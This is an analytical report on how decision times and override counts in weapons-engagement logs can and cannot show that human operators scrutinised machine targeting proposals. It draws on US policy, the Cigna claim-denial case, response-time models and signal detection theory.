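# Decision times and override rates as evidence of operator scrutiny in weapons engagements

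## The engagement decision and what its record contains

In many weapon systems, software picks out a possible target and proposes an attack, and a person decides whether the attack goes ahead. Whether that person exercises judgement matters to commanders, courts and parliaments. People who try to find out often look at how long operators spend on each decision and how often they refuse, change or call off the proposed attack.

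Suppose a log covers 1,000 such proposals. Operators stopped or changed 20 of them, and the typical decision took 12 seconds. These totals could be the same whether the operators checked every proposal and found nearly all of them sound, or approved 980 attacks out of habit and stopped or changed the other 20 for reasons to do with the weather. To tell the difference, an investigator has to know which events the log records and when it records them.

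### From detection to release

An *engagement* is the use of a weapon against one target, from the proposal to attack it until the weapon takes effect or someone calls off the attack. The example here is an invented ground-based system that monitors a road for missile launchers. The times are illustrative, and real systems will differ in which engagement events they store.

| Step | What happens | Event in the log | Time stamp |
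|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A sensor picks up a moving object | New track | 14:02:07 |
| Identification | Software labels the object a launcher | Label and confidence score | 14:02:11 |
| Proposal | Software recommends an attack | Proposal number | 14:02:12 |
| Display | The proposal appears on the operator's screen | Screen event | 14:02:14 |
| Human decision | The operator presses "approve" | Account name and choice | 14:02:26 |
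| Release | The weapon leaves the launcher | Launch signal | 14:02:31 |
| Effect or abort | The weapon hits, or the operator calls it off | Impact or abort command | 14:02:50 |

A *machine proposal*, the recommendation in the third row, is an output that singles out a particular person or object for attack and goes to a human for approval or veto. *Decision latency* is the time from the display of the proposal to the operator's recorded decision, here 12 seconds. For the same engagement, measuring from when the software forms the proposal would give 14 seconds, and measuring from detection to release would give 24 seconds.

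In the table, only the decision and a possible abort come from a person, and the entry for the decision contains little detail. A more complete log would also include the image and confidence score shown on the screen at 14:02:26. Software may keep revising its identification after the proposal appears, so an investigator who has only the final score cannot tell what the operator was looking at.

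### When silence counts as consent

A system in *approval mode* attacks only after a human consents, while one in *veto mode* attacks unless a human stops it. Veto mode suits defence against fast incoming threats. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to legislate on human involvement in lethal decisions, points out that weapons able to fire without a human pulling the trigger for each shot are decades old. Its examples include the Phalanx close-range ship-defence gun, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot air-defence batteries.

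If the operator in the road example does nothing in approval mode, the proposal lapses and the vehicle drives on. In veto mode, the weapon fires when a countdown runs out, because the system is designed to take the lack of a keystroke as consent. The log then shows a release with no operator action before it. The record is the same whether the operator studied the image and agreed, was dealing with another alarm, or had left the chair.

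The meaning of the 12-second figure therefore depends on the mode. In approval mode, the log shows when the operator responded to nearly every proposal. In veto mode, it may show operator responses only for the 20 vetoes, so a "typical decision time" comes either from those 20 unusual cases or from the length of the countdown, which an engineer chose. Neither figure measures how long anyone thought about the 980 attacks that went through. A designer can partly fix this by requiring the operator to acknowledge each proposal, though acknowledging may become a habit.

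### Fire control and target lists

The operator in the example works at fire control, with the weapon ready and the target in view, and release follows within seconds. Other people approve targets long before that point. An intelligence analyst may review names or buildings that software has proposed for a target list, days before any strike. The analyst's approval only moves an entry to the next stage, where other people may choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians and give the order. They may also recheck the identification, or they may treat it as settled because the target is on the list.

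A 12-second decision at an air-defence console with a missile inbound is different evidence of scrutiny from a 12-second review of a name in an office, which is the setting of the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza. When a target on a list is approved in advance, a family can also move back into the building before the strike, and the time stamp on the analyst's approval cannot show whether anyone considered the circumstances on the day.

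The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which uses machine learning to pick out objects of interest in drone footage and other intelligence, is closer to the list end. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that the algorithm identifies targets and humans decide what to do with them. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that selects targets and directs weapons should count as a weapon system, because the lethal decision is made there and not in the drone that carries it out. If the Pentagon took that view, an approval at an analyst's desk would probably come under the same rules as one at a weapon console.

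Even within the crew that carries out a strike, more than one person may share the decision. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a first-person-view drone takes three to six people, according to CSIS: a pilot for each drone, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the engagement call. A log that timestamps only the pilot's keystroke would miss the commander's deliberation, which may have taken place over a radio.

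Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* spreads the judgement more widely, across the designers who choose training data and build the interface, the commanders who set limits of area, time and target type, and the operators who guide, observe and terminate. On this account, operators may have the least control. A commander who confines a system to an empty stretch of desert removes many bad proposals before any operator sees them, so operators have less to override and the log is likely to contain fewer overrides.

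### Rejection, modification and abort

An *override* is any operator action that stops or changes a machine proposal. *Rejection* means refusing the proposal. For example, the software labels a long vehicle a missile launcher, but the operator recognises a fire engine with its ladder folded and presses "reject". *Modification* means approving the proposal in altered form, as when the operator accepts that the vehicle is a launcher but moves the aim point away from a nearby house. *Abort* means calling off an engagement after approval or after it has begun, as when a bus comes round the bend while the missile is in flight and the operator steers the missile into a field.

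These actions correspond closely to what *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls real-time oversight, in which a person halts, modifies or overrides a single output before it does harm. The paper's framework covers AI in general, with a worked example from radiology, and separates real-time oversight from slower kinds, such as noticing over weeks that a model has drifted and retraining it. An override count measures only real-time oversight. A unit that deserves credit for reporting a recurring fault and getting the software corrected might show fewer overrides afterwards.

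A log that records only "not executed" doesn't distinguish an abort from a lapse. An abort is evidence that someone was still watching after the approval, though it can also mean that the approval came too soon. A lapse occurs in approval mode when the operator does nothing and the target disappears. It is not an override, because nobody acted. If a unit counts lapses as overrides, the 20 overrides could become 60, even though no operator objected to the additional 40 engagements.

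### Scrutiny and automation bias

The investigator hopes to find *scrutiny*, which here means examination of a proposal that could change the operator's decision if the proposal were wrong. This definition is testable because it depends on the decision rather than the operator's effort. If an operator approved an attack on a launcher, the test is whether the same operator would have decided differently had the vehicle been a fire engine. An operator who would have approved the attack anyway did not scrutinize the proposal, however long they looked at it.

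An operator can pay attention to a target without scrutinizing it. If a launcher and a fire engine look the same in a thermal image, the operator may stare at it for 12 seconds without seeing anything that could change the decision. With a sharp daylight picture, a two-second glance may be enough to tell them apart. An operator who rejects every proposal is not exercising scrutiny either, since the answer would be the same for both vehicles.

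According to Gaube and colleagues, detecting errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. In a weapons engagement, the operator needs evidence that would look different if the proposal were wrong, enough skill to read it, and a stop command that takes effect in time. Without these, diligence does not help. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

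Scrutiny comes in degrees, since an operator might catch most wrong proposals of one type and few of another. Judging it also usually means asking what the operator would have done if the proposal had been wrong. When an operator approves a sound proposal, no entry in the log can establish whether they would have rejected a wrong version of it.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence. In the road example, the ladder is visible and the operator would have recognised a fire engine in an unlabelled picture, but approves the proposal because the word "launcher" appears beside the image. Quick acceptance is not necessarily bias. An operator who has seen a system make hundreds of correct identifications has some reason to trust the next one, and Gaube and colleagues count both trust in well-functioning AI and intervention when its output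 is wrong as parts of appropriate reliance. Just Security lists automation bias alongside vigilance fatigue and cognitive overload. The operator presses "approve" in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Rest may help a tired operator and fewer simultaneous proposals may help an overloaded one, while a biased operator may have had both and still rely on the label. Americans for Responsible Innovation goes further and claims that automation bias, short decision windows and the speed of machines systematically turn supervision into rubber-stamping. Showing that automation bias exists does not establish this claim, which is about how often operators fail.

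### What US policy asks of the human

In the United States the governing text is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. An *autonomous weapon system*, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator and time the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over the choice of target. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank.

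Approval mode fits the semi-autonomous class because the operator's consent counts as the act of selection. Veto mode fits the autonomous subclass that the department calls operator-supervised, in which operators can step in and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable. Even so, Tan (2026) opens *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* with the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

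The Department of Defense generally requires senior officials to approve autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts semi-autonomous systems that have no autonomous mode and some operator-supervised systems, such as those that defend ships and bases against incoming materiel in time-critical or saturation attacks. A weapon is classified as semi-autonomous based on how its makers intend it to work, so it keeps that classification even if an operator approves every engagement after two seconds.

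The department also requires the designers of both classes to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the commanders and operators who use force. The glossary doesn't define that phrase, so its meaning has to be inferred from the related requirements. A system must complete engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. The interface must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Before fielding a system that goes to senior review, officials must verify that its interface, doctrine and training have been shown to allow such judgement. These requirements concern the opportunity to exercise judgement, and the directive sets no minimum decision time or expected override rate. Because the requirement covers commanders as well as operators, judgement exercised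 in planning also counts.

The 2023 reissue changed little of this. The official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new definition of an autonomous weapon dropped the word "human" before "operator". The edit seems to have had little effect, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

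A larger revision may be coming. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite. The deadline was 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, but no reissued text was evident by early October, so the January 2023 version appears to be the latest public one.

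### Why these two numbers

Decision times and override counts attract attention partly because they are easy to record. A system that displays a proposal and waits for a keystroke already registers both events, and storing them takes a few bytes. Anyone with access can then compare units or months, and a minister can quote the result. The Department of Defense directive calls for the technologies in these weapons to be auditable by relevant personnel. It also makes the department's director of operational test and evaluation responsible for standards on data collection after fielding, but it doesn't mention either measure by name.

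The log contains no such record of attention. An operator who compares the thermal image with the map and one who is distracted can press the same key at the same second. A more detailed log would provide somewhat better evidence, because it would show when the operator zoomed in or opened a second sensor feed, and an eye tracker could record where the operator looked. But an operator can look straight at the ladder without weighing it against the label. In the log of 1,000 proposals, 980 entries look the same whether the operator acted with care or out of habit. The other 20 show that somebody did something, but they may not include the reason, because the system may have had no prompt for it.

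## What the time spent on a decision can show

Suppose the operator of the road-monitoring system watches a vehicle on the screen for six minutes. The software then proposes an attack, and the operator approves it four seconds later. Decision latency is measured from the display of the proposal, so it is four seconds here. An investigator who measures from when the operator first opened the track gets 364 seconds, which is also correct.

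### Where the clock starts and stops

The 4 seconds between the proposal and the approval leave out nearly everything the operator saw. If the vehicle drove out of a military depot and raised a launch rail during the six minutes the track was open, the operator had probably reached a view before the software proposed anything. Another operator might first see the vehicle when the proposal appears and also approve it in 4 seconds, with much less to go on. The six-minute figure can overstate viewing time, because an operator with five other tracks open may have looked at this one for only 30 of the 360 seconds. Adding up the periods when the track filled the main window would give a closer estimate, though it would still include any minutes the operator spent talking to a colleague.

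The measured decision time also depends on when the clock stops. After approving, the operator may have another 20 seconds in which an abort would still work, and a careful operator will keep watching. Stopping the clock at approval leaves out this scrutiny, while running it until impact includes those seconds even if the operator has already turned to the next proposal.

Queues inflate latency when it is measured from the moment a proposal appears. If three proposals appear together and the operator spends 10 seconds on each in turn, the latencies are 10, 20 and 30 seconds. The average is 20 seconds, although no proposal got more than 10 seconds of attention. Longer latencies in a busy hour may therefore reflect waiting rather than closer scrutiny. Starting the clock when the operator opens a proposal removes the waiting time, if the software records that event. Latency can also include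 time when the operator has left the console, or has finished checking and is waiting for a friendly aircraft to clear the area.

When a drone crew's commander decides whether to engage, the pilot's response time may measure only how quickly the pilot carried out the order. Anyone calculating a time for the whole crew has to decide whether a minute in which three people watched the same picture counts as one minute or three. Each of the three may also assume that another has checked the identification, so a crew can record long times even when nobody has checked it.

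In veto mode, a decision time can be recorded only when the operator acts, because otherwise nothing marks the end of the decision. Suppose the countdown lasts 15 seconds and operators vetoed 20 of 1,000 proposals, after 6 seconds on average. Entering the full countdown for the other 980 raises the average to 14.8 seconds, but neither figure measures how long operators spent considering those proposals. The veto times do show that operators could intervene before the countdown ran out.

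### What a short time rules out

Short and long times differ in strength as evidence. Suppose an operator can tell a launcher from a fire engine only by looking at a second sensor feed, which takes 3 seconds to load and at least 2 to examine. An operator who approves 4 seconds after the proposal appears cannot have opened and examined the feed in that time, however skilled. The time rules out only that step, though, because the operator may have had the feed open beforehand or a colleague may have checked it.

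An approval after 60 seconds doesn't show that the operator scrutinised the target. The operator had time to examine the feed, but may have spent the minute on the telephone. They may also have struggled with a poor image and then more or less guessed. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains that, in the standard psychological model of simple choices, evidence that barely favours either answer produces long response times and accuracy close to chance.

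Very short decision times can show that people approved decisions without properly examining them, as a civilian case illustrates. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews to report how doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected claims. An algorithm flagged claims for tests or procedures that the company did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and a Cigna doctor signed the denials. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Regulators told the reporters that they expect such doctors to examine patient records and use their expertise, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

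Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the process let doctors reject claims without examining them. It added that the reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care. The company declined to answer further questions.

The 1.2 seconds is an average and probably not the time a doctor spent reading any particular file. One former Cigna doctor described signing denials in batches, 50 in 10 seconds, which comes to 0.2 seconds each. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records. The average alone could not have shown this, because it would also have been 1.2 seconds if the doctors had studied one claim in every hundred for two minutes and signed the other 99 unseen.

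The average does set an upper limit on how many claims the doctors can have examined properly. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 360,000 seconds, or 100 hours. If a proper look at a file takes at least two minutes, the doctors can have given one to at most 3,000 claims, or 1% of the total. The same calculation, an instance of Markov's inequality, applies to weapons. Dividing the average latency by the shortest time in which anyone could examine the evidence gives the largest share of proposals that operators can have examined during the measured time. If the average is 12 seconds and a check takes at least 20, that share is 60%. The limit for the 20-second reviews reported from Gaza also depends on what the reviewer had to look at.

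People did exercise judgement elsewhere in Cigna's process. Alan Muney, a Cigna executive and former paediatrician, had worked with his team to list the tests that suited each diagnosis. Patients could also appeal, though Cigna expected only about 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test the company refused to pay for, lost his first appeal. He won seven months after the test, when an outside doctor reviewed his medical record and found the test justified. Muney was in a similar position to a commander who limits in advance what a weapon may attack. The rule may be sensible, but someone still has to notice the case that doesn't fit it, and a person who signs in 1.2 seconds has no time to do that.

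### Averages and distributions

Two weapons units might both average 12 seconds per decision. In the first, nearly every decision takes between 10 and 14 seconds. In the second, operators decide 800 of 1,000 proposals in 3 seconds each and spend 48 seconds on each of the other 200. If opening and examining the second feed takes at least 5 seconds, operators in the first unit had time to do it for nearly every proposal, while those in the second unit had time for only 200 of the 1,000. The average alone does not show this difference. The median would help, since it is 3 seconds in the second unit, and the share of decisions under 5 seconds would help more.

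The second unit may be no worse than the first. Its operators may have recognised 800 plain cases at a glance and saved their time for the 200 doubtful ones, while the first unit's operators may have pressed "approve" after a habitual pause. To find out, the investigator has to check which proposals got the 48 seconds. The order of the decisions is also informative. Fifty approvals within the same ten seconds suggest that someone approved a batch at once, as at Cigna, and decision times that shrink through a night shift suggest fatigue or a growing routine.

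### Rapid guessing in examinations

Educational researchers have a similar problem with students who click through a test because the result doesn't matter to them. Researchers can ask students afterwards how hard they tried, but *Impact of Time of Day* (2026) lists three problems with this: students may misreport their effort to look good, may confuse doing badly with not trying, and may have tried harder in some parts of the test than in others. Operators asked at the end of a shift whether they checked each proposal would have stronger reasons to misreport.

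In 2005 Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed *response-time effort*, an index based on response times. It uses a threshold for each question, a time too short for anyone to have read the question and worked out an answer. A response below the threshold counts as a rapid guess, and any other response counts as an attempt to solve the question. The index is the number of attempts divided by the number of questions, so a student who makes 34 attempts on a 40-question test scores 0.85.

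Researchers can set the threshold from the length of the question or from the distribution of times, in which rapid guesses often form a separate early peak. They can then check the threshold against the answers. On a four-option question, responses faster than the threshold should be right about a quarter of the time, and slower ones more often. A student who daydreams for a minute and then guesses still counts as having made an attempt, so the index can overstate effort.

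For an operator, the equivalent index would be the share of proposals with a latency at or above the threshold. How informative it would be depends on the console. Wise and Gao (2017) write in *A general approach to measuring test-taking effort on computer-based tests* that response-time effort is meant for multiple-choice questions that a student must answer before moving on. An approval-mode console that presents one proposal at a time meets that condition, but a veto-mode console doesn't, nor does a queue in which the operator can leave one proposal open while working on another.

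A student also sees the question for the first time when the clock starts. A 4-second approval from the operator who had watched the vehicle for six minutes would count as a "rapid guess", so a unit would have to start the clock earlier or leave such cases out. The threshold would have to vary with the evidence, because one thermal image takes less time to check than three video feeds. To check the threshold against the answers, investigators would need a set of proposals they already know to be right or wrong. Operators who learn where the threshold lies can also wait until it has passed, as they can with enforced delays.

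### Clear evidence or a low standard of proof

When an operator can read the evidence in a moment, no threshold on decision time can distinguish a check from a guess. A fast approval may mean that the evidence was clear, or that the operator required very little of it before agreeing. Psychologists use the *diffusion model* to separate these two explanations in laboratory data.

The model treats a choice between two answers as a running total of noisy evidence. Each moment of looking moves the operator's total towards "approve" or "reject", and the operator responds when it reaches the boundary for either answer. *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference* (Dutilh, Annis and colleagues, 2018) describes four quantities that researchers estimate. The *accumulation rate* is the average speed at which evidence moves the total towards the correct answer, and it is high when the picture is sharp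 or the viewer is skilled. The *boundary separation* is the distance between the two boundaries, and a wider separation represents more caution. The *starting point* may be nearer to one boundary, which represents a bias towards that answer before any evidence arrives. *Non-decision time* is the time spent taking in the display and pressing the key.

The total X changes over a short time dt by v dt + s dW, where v is the accumulation rate, dW is random noise and s is its strength. Latency is the time X takes to reach a boundary plus the non-decision time. Two invented operators, both with s = 1 and a non-decision time of 1 second, illustrate what the model implies.

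| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation rate, v | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Evidence needed to approve, c | 2.65 | 0.9 |
| Evidence needed to reject, r | 2.65 | 7.1 |
| Average latency on sound proposals | 4.0 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
| Sound proposals rejected | about 1% | about 1% |
| Wrong proposals approved | about 1% | about 60% |

Operator A has a clear picture and requires the same amount of evidence to approve as to reject. Operator B has a poor picture, approves on slight evidence and rejects only on overwhelming evidence. When a proposal is wrong, the evidence tends towards rejection for both operators, but noise may still cause the total to reach the approval boundary first. The probability of such a wrong approval is (e^(2vr) − 1) / (e^(2v(r + c)) − 1), which is about 0.01 for A and 0.60 for B. If 20 of 1,000 proposals were wrong, A would probably approve none of them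 and B about 12.

On the 980 sound proposals, A and B have the same average decision time and reject about the same small number. B's times would be more spread out, with many very quick approvals and a few very slow decisions, but a mixture of easy and hard proposals could spread out A's times as well. To tell the operators apart with any confidence, the investigator needs to know how often each approves wrong proposals and how often each rejects sound ones. The second rate matters because an operator who rejects everything would approve no wrong proposals.

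Experimenters can record whether each decision was correct as well as how long it took. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment on automated advice, the researchers scored the acceptance of right advice and the rejection of wrong advice separately, and used decision times only from correct decisions. Error times can also be useful. According to *Neurobiological Models of Two-Choice Decision Making*, the model can account for errors that are slower than correct answers if the strength of the evidence varies between trials. Errors that are faster than correct answers need a different explanation, such as a starting point that is sometimes close to the wrong boundary. A weapons log usually contains the operator's choices and times but doesn't identify which choices were errors.

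Dutilh and colleagues' own experiment shows how little decision times reveal without error rates. Twenty psychology students judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right. When the researchers told them to hurry, they averaged 0.49 seconds on easy trials and 0.52 on hard ones. The times barely differed, yet accuracy fell from 85% on easy trials to 75% on hard ones. When the researchers asked for accuracy instead, the students took 0.63 seconds on easy trials and 0.75 on hard ones, and got 95% and 86% right.

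The researchers then sent 14 sets of these data to 17 teams of specialists. For each set, the teams had to infer whether the ease of the task, the students' caution, their bias or their non-decision time differed between two conditions. On average they got 71% of the answers right. Several teams used a related model, the linear ballistic accumulator, and often mistook a change in caution for a change in ease, a mistake that an investigator of fast approvals would want to avoid. The teams knew whether each response was correct. Dutilh and colleagues had also favoured conditions with many errors when they assembled the data, because many of the models rely on errors.

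*Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that more closely parallel approving or rejecting a proposal. In each, 46 people saw X-rays with advice on whether they showed a fracture, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. Participants took 90 milliseconds longer in the first experiment and 47 milliseconds longer in the second when the advice was labeled as coming from AI rather than a human. The delay could mean that the AI label made the evidence seem weaker, or that participants wanted more evidence before answering. The fitted models supported the second explanation, though the effect was small. Participants agreed with correct advice on 82% to 84% of trials and with wrong advice on 22% to 26%.

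Van Maanen and colleagues could fit their models because they knew which bones were broken and had set the advice to be wrong on more than a third of the trials. A targeting system with that error rate would probably not stay in service. They also point out that high accuracy makes differences in caution hard to identify, so the method works worst when operators and software both perform well.

Researchers typically apply the diffusion model to very fast choices between two answers, as *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes, although some have used it for tasks that take several seconds. An operator who opens a second feed and asks a colleague is doing more than adding up evidence from one picture. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelking*, from 2026, describes a model closer to operational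 settings, which covers how automated advice affects people who judge whether two aircraft will pass too close to each other. For weapons engagements, the diffusion model is more useful for showing which data are missing than for estimating an operator's caution.

### Fast decisions by experts

The main objection to treating short decision times as suspicious is that experienced people often decide quickly because they know what they are looking at. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews, who have no time to list their options. The commanders usually thought of only one course of action, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. The commanders recognised the situation as a familiar type, which brought a plausible action to mind, and then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. If the action had a flaw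 they modified it, and if they couldn't easily fix the flaw they went on to the next most plausible action. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision-making*, and researchers have since found the same pattern in military command and on offshore oil installations.

On this account, an operator who knows how a launcher raises its rail may need only a second or two to identify one. The operator has still examined the target, because they would have decided differently if they had seen a ladder instead of a rail. They may not be able to explain afterwards how they recognized it. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not describe how they did it. Researchers had to take them through specific cases to find the signs they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.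 A blank "reason" field in a log is therefore weak evidence that a skilled operator failed to examine the target.

Klein later worked with Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgements go wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a fast judgement. The situation must contain valid cues, meaning signs that reliably accompany what the expert is judging, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgement is sound. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus among researchers that intuitive expertise exists but develops only under specifiable conditions.

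Weapons operators may meet the first condition for some targets. Kahneman and Klein give warfare as an example of an environment that is uncertain but regular enough for skill to develop. They also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise among photo interpreters but poor performance among intelligence analysts. Shanteau thought people were more likely to develop skill when the material they judged did not change. By that reasoning, an operator who identifies vehicles in still images would be more likely to develop skill than an analyst who infers from scattered reports that someone belongs to an armed group.

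Feedback is the harder condition to meet. An operator who approves an attack sees an explosion but may never learn who was in the vehicle. If the operator rejects the proposal, the vehicle drives away and usually nobody finds out what it was. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between them, he infected them and made his predictions come true. An army that records every vehicle it destroys as a launcher would similarly mislead its operators. A simulator that reveals the right answer after each decision can supply the missing feedback, as long as its images resemble those the operator will see in the field.

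Kahneman and Klein also warn that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, so operators who learned to recognise vehicles unaided may stop using that skill once software labels the vehicles for them. The USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, had the most advanced equipment of its day, but in 1988 its crew still mistook an Iranian airliner for a threat and shot it down. The US Navy responded with a research programme on decision-making under stress.

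Even a well-trained operator will be expert in only part of the job. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule among professionals; auditors, for instance, may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at detecting fraud. An operator may be able to recognise a launcher in two seconds but have no comparable basis for judging in that time whether a family is still in the house beside it.

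## Why one override rate has several explanations

Operators stopped or changed 20 of the 1,000 proposals in the road-monitoring system's log. The *override rate*, R, is the share of all machine proposals that operators override, so here it is 2%. A very short decision time rules out any check that takes longer, but an override rate of 2% rules out much less because R includes overrides of both sound and wrong proposals.

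### One equation with three unknowns

The *system error rate*, e, is the share of proposals that are wrong by whatever standard the investigator uses, such as whether the vehicle is a launcher. The *detection rate*, h, is the share of wrong proposals that operators override. The *false override rate*, f, is the share of sound proposals that they override. The false override rate includes overrides for unrelated reasons such as fog, so a false override need not be a mistake.

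Wrong proposals make up a share e of the total, and operators override a share h of them, which contributes e × h to the override rate. Sound proposals make up the remaining 1 − e, and operators override a share f of those. Adding the two contributions gives

R = e·h + (1 − e)·f

The log gives R, but one equation is not enough to determine the other three quantities. The three hypothetical units below each overrode 20 of 1,000 proposals (figures rounded).

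| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error rate, e | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate, h | 90% | 11% | 2% |
| False override rate, f | 0.2% | 1% | 2% |
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides of wrong proposals | 18 | 11 | 2 |
| Overrides of sound proposals | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Wrong proposals that pass | 2 | 89 | 98 |

Unit A has good software and operators who catch most of its mistakes. Unit B's software is wrong five times as often, and its operators catch about one mistake in nine. Unit C has the same software as B, but its operators override at random, with a one-in-fifty chance of rejecting each proposal.

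If an investigator knew h and f, they could calculate the error rate from the override rate: e = (R − f) / (h − f). For Unit B this is 1% divided by 10%, which gives the correct error rate of 10%. The formula doesn't work for Unit C because h and f are equal, so the denominator is zero. Unit C's operators override at random, so their override rate stays the same however often the software is wrong. If half of its proposals were wrong, the log would still contain about 20 overrides.

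The error rate and the detection rate may also move together. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares automation bias in cadets at the US Military Academy and in the general public, cites earlier research finding that the accuracy of a decision-support system significantly influences the bias. Suppose operators defer more to better software, and an update halves the number of wrong proposals from 40 to 20 per 1,000 while the operators' detection rate drops from 90% to 50%. With f at 0.2%, overrides fall from about 38 to 12. The software has improved, as the falling rate might suggest, but the number of wrong proposals that pass has risen from 4 to 10.

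### What an independent error rate adds

If the investigator can find out e from a source other than the overrides, such as later checks on a sample of proposals, the override rate becomes much more informative. The term (1 − e)·f cannot be negative, so e·h cannot be larger than R. Dividing by e gives an upper limit on the detection rate:

h ≤ R / e

With an error rate of 10% and an override rate of 2%, operators caught at most 20% of the errors, and at least 80% passed. In the log, 100 proposals were wrong and operators made only 20 overrides. Even if every override fell on a wrong proposal, 80 wrong ones went through. This holds however long the operators looked and whatever their reasons were. (Journalists reported the same 10% error figure for Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants.)

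The limit is useful only when the error rate is higher than the override rate. In Unit A both are 2%, so the formula allows any detection rate up to 100%. The limit is also only as accurate as the estimate of e. If the investigator can estimate only that between 5% and 15% of proposals were wrong, the highest possible detection rate is between 13% and 40%. Recorded reasons for overrides can lower the limit. If 9 of the 20 overrides were of sound proposals that operators stopped because of fog, operators can have caught at most 11 of the 100 errors.

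The calculation also assumes that e describes the same proposals the operators saw. Suppose an analyst removes 90 of the 100 wrong proposals before the rest reach the console. The operators then receive 910 proposals, of which 10 are wrong, an error rate of 1.1%. An investigator who applied the original 10% would blame the operators for missing errors they never saw.

"Wrong" must also mean the same thing throughout. If e counts only mistaken identity, an operator who rejects a correctly identified launcher because a school bus is parked beside it has made a false override, though probably a good decision. Under a standard that includes harm to civilians, that rejection would be correct, but the errors would also include all the cases in which operators should have seen a bus and didn't. A proposal may also be sound when it appears on the screen and wrong 20 seconds later, so the investigator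 has to decide whether to judge it at display, approval or impact.

Whether a vehicle is a launcher is a question of fact, even if nobody ever finds out the answer, but other standards are less settled. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out that some legal requirements are hard to turn into tests because they lack a clear ground truth. One example they give is fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Judging how much expected harm to civilians is too much in a weapons engagement raises a similar difficulty. If one lawyer reviews the 1,000 proposals and finds 30 wrong while another finds 120, the same 20 overrides give upper limits of 67% and 17% on the share of wrong proposals that operators overrode.

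A low limit on h doesn't by itself show that the operators were at fault. If 70 of the 100 wrongly proposed vehicles look exactly like launchers on the screen, operators could have caught only the other 30, except by luck. Operators who caught 20 of those 30 did fairly well with what they could see, although 80 wrong proposals still passed.

### Ability and willingness

Operators may fail to override a wrong proposal because they cannot tell that it is wrong, or because they want more evidence before they contradict the software. *Signal detection theory* separates these two explanations. In the theory, each proposal looks suspicious to the operator to some degree. Wrong proposals look more suspicious on average, but the impressions are noisy, so some sound proposals look more suspicious than some wrong ones. The operator overrides a proposal when the suspicion passes a level called the *criterion*.

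The ability to tell wrong from sound is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations and written d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. For Unit A, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(0.2%) is −2.88, so d′ is about 4.2. For Unit B, d′ is −1.23 minus −2.33, or about 1.1. For Unit C, the two rates are equal, so d′ is 0.

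*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses a common formula for the criterion, c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]. When the response is an override, a higher c means that the operator wants more evidence before stepping in. The values are about 0.8 for Unit A, 1.8 for Unit B and 2.1 for Unit C. All three units lean towards approval, but Unit A's operators distinguish wrong proposals from sound ones well enough to catch most errors.

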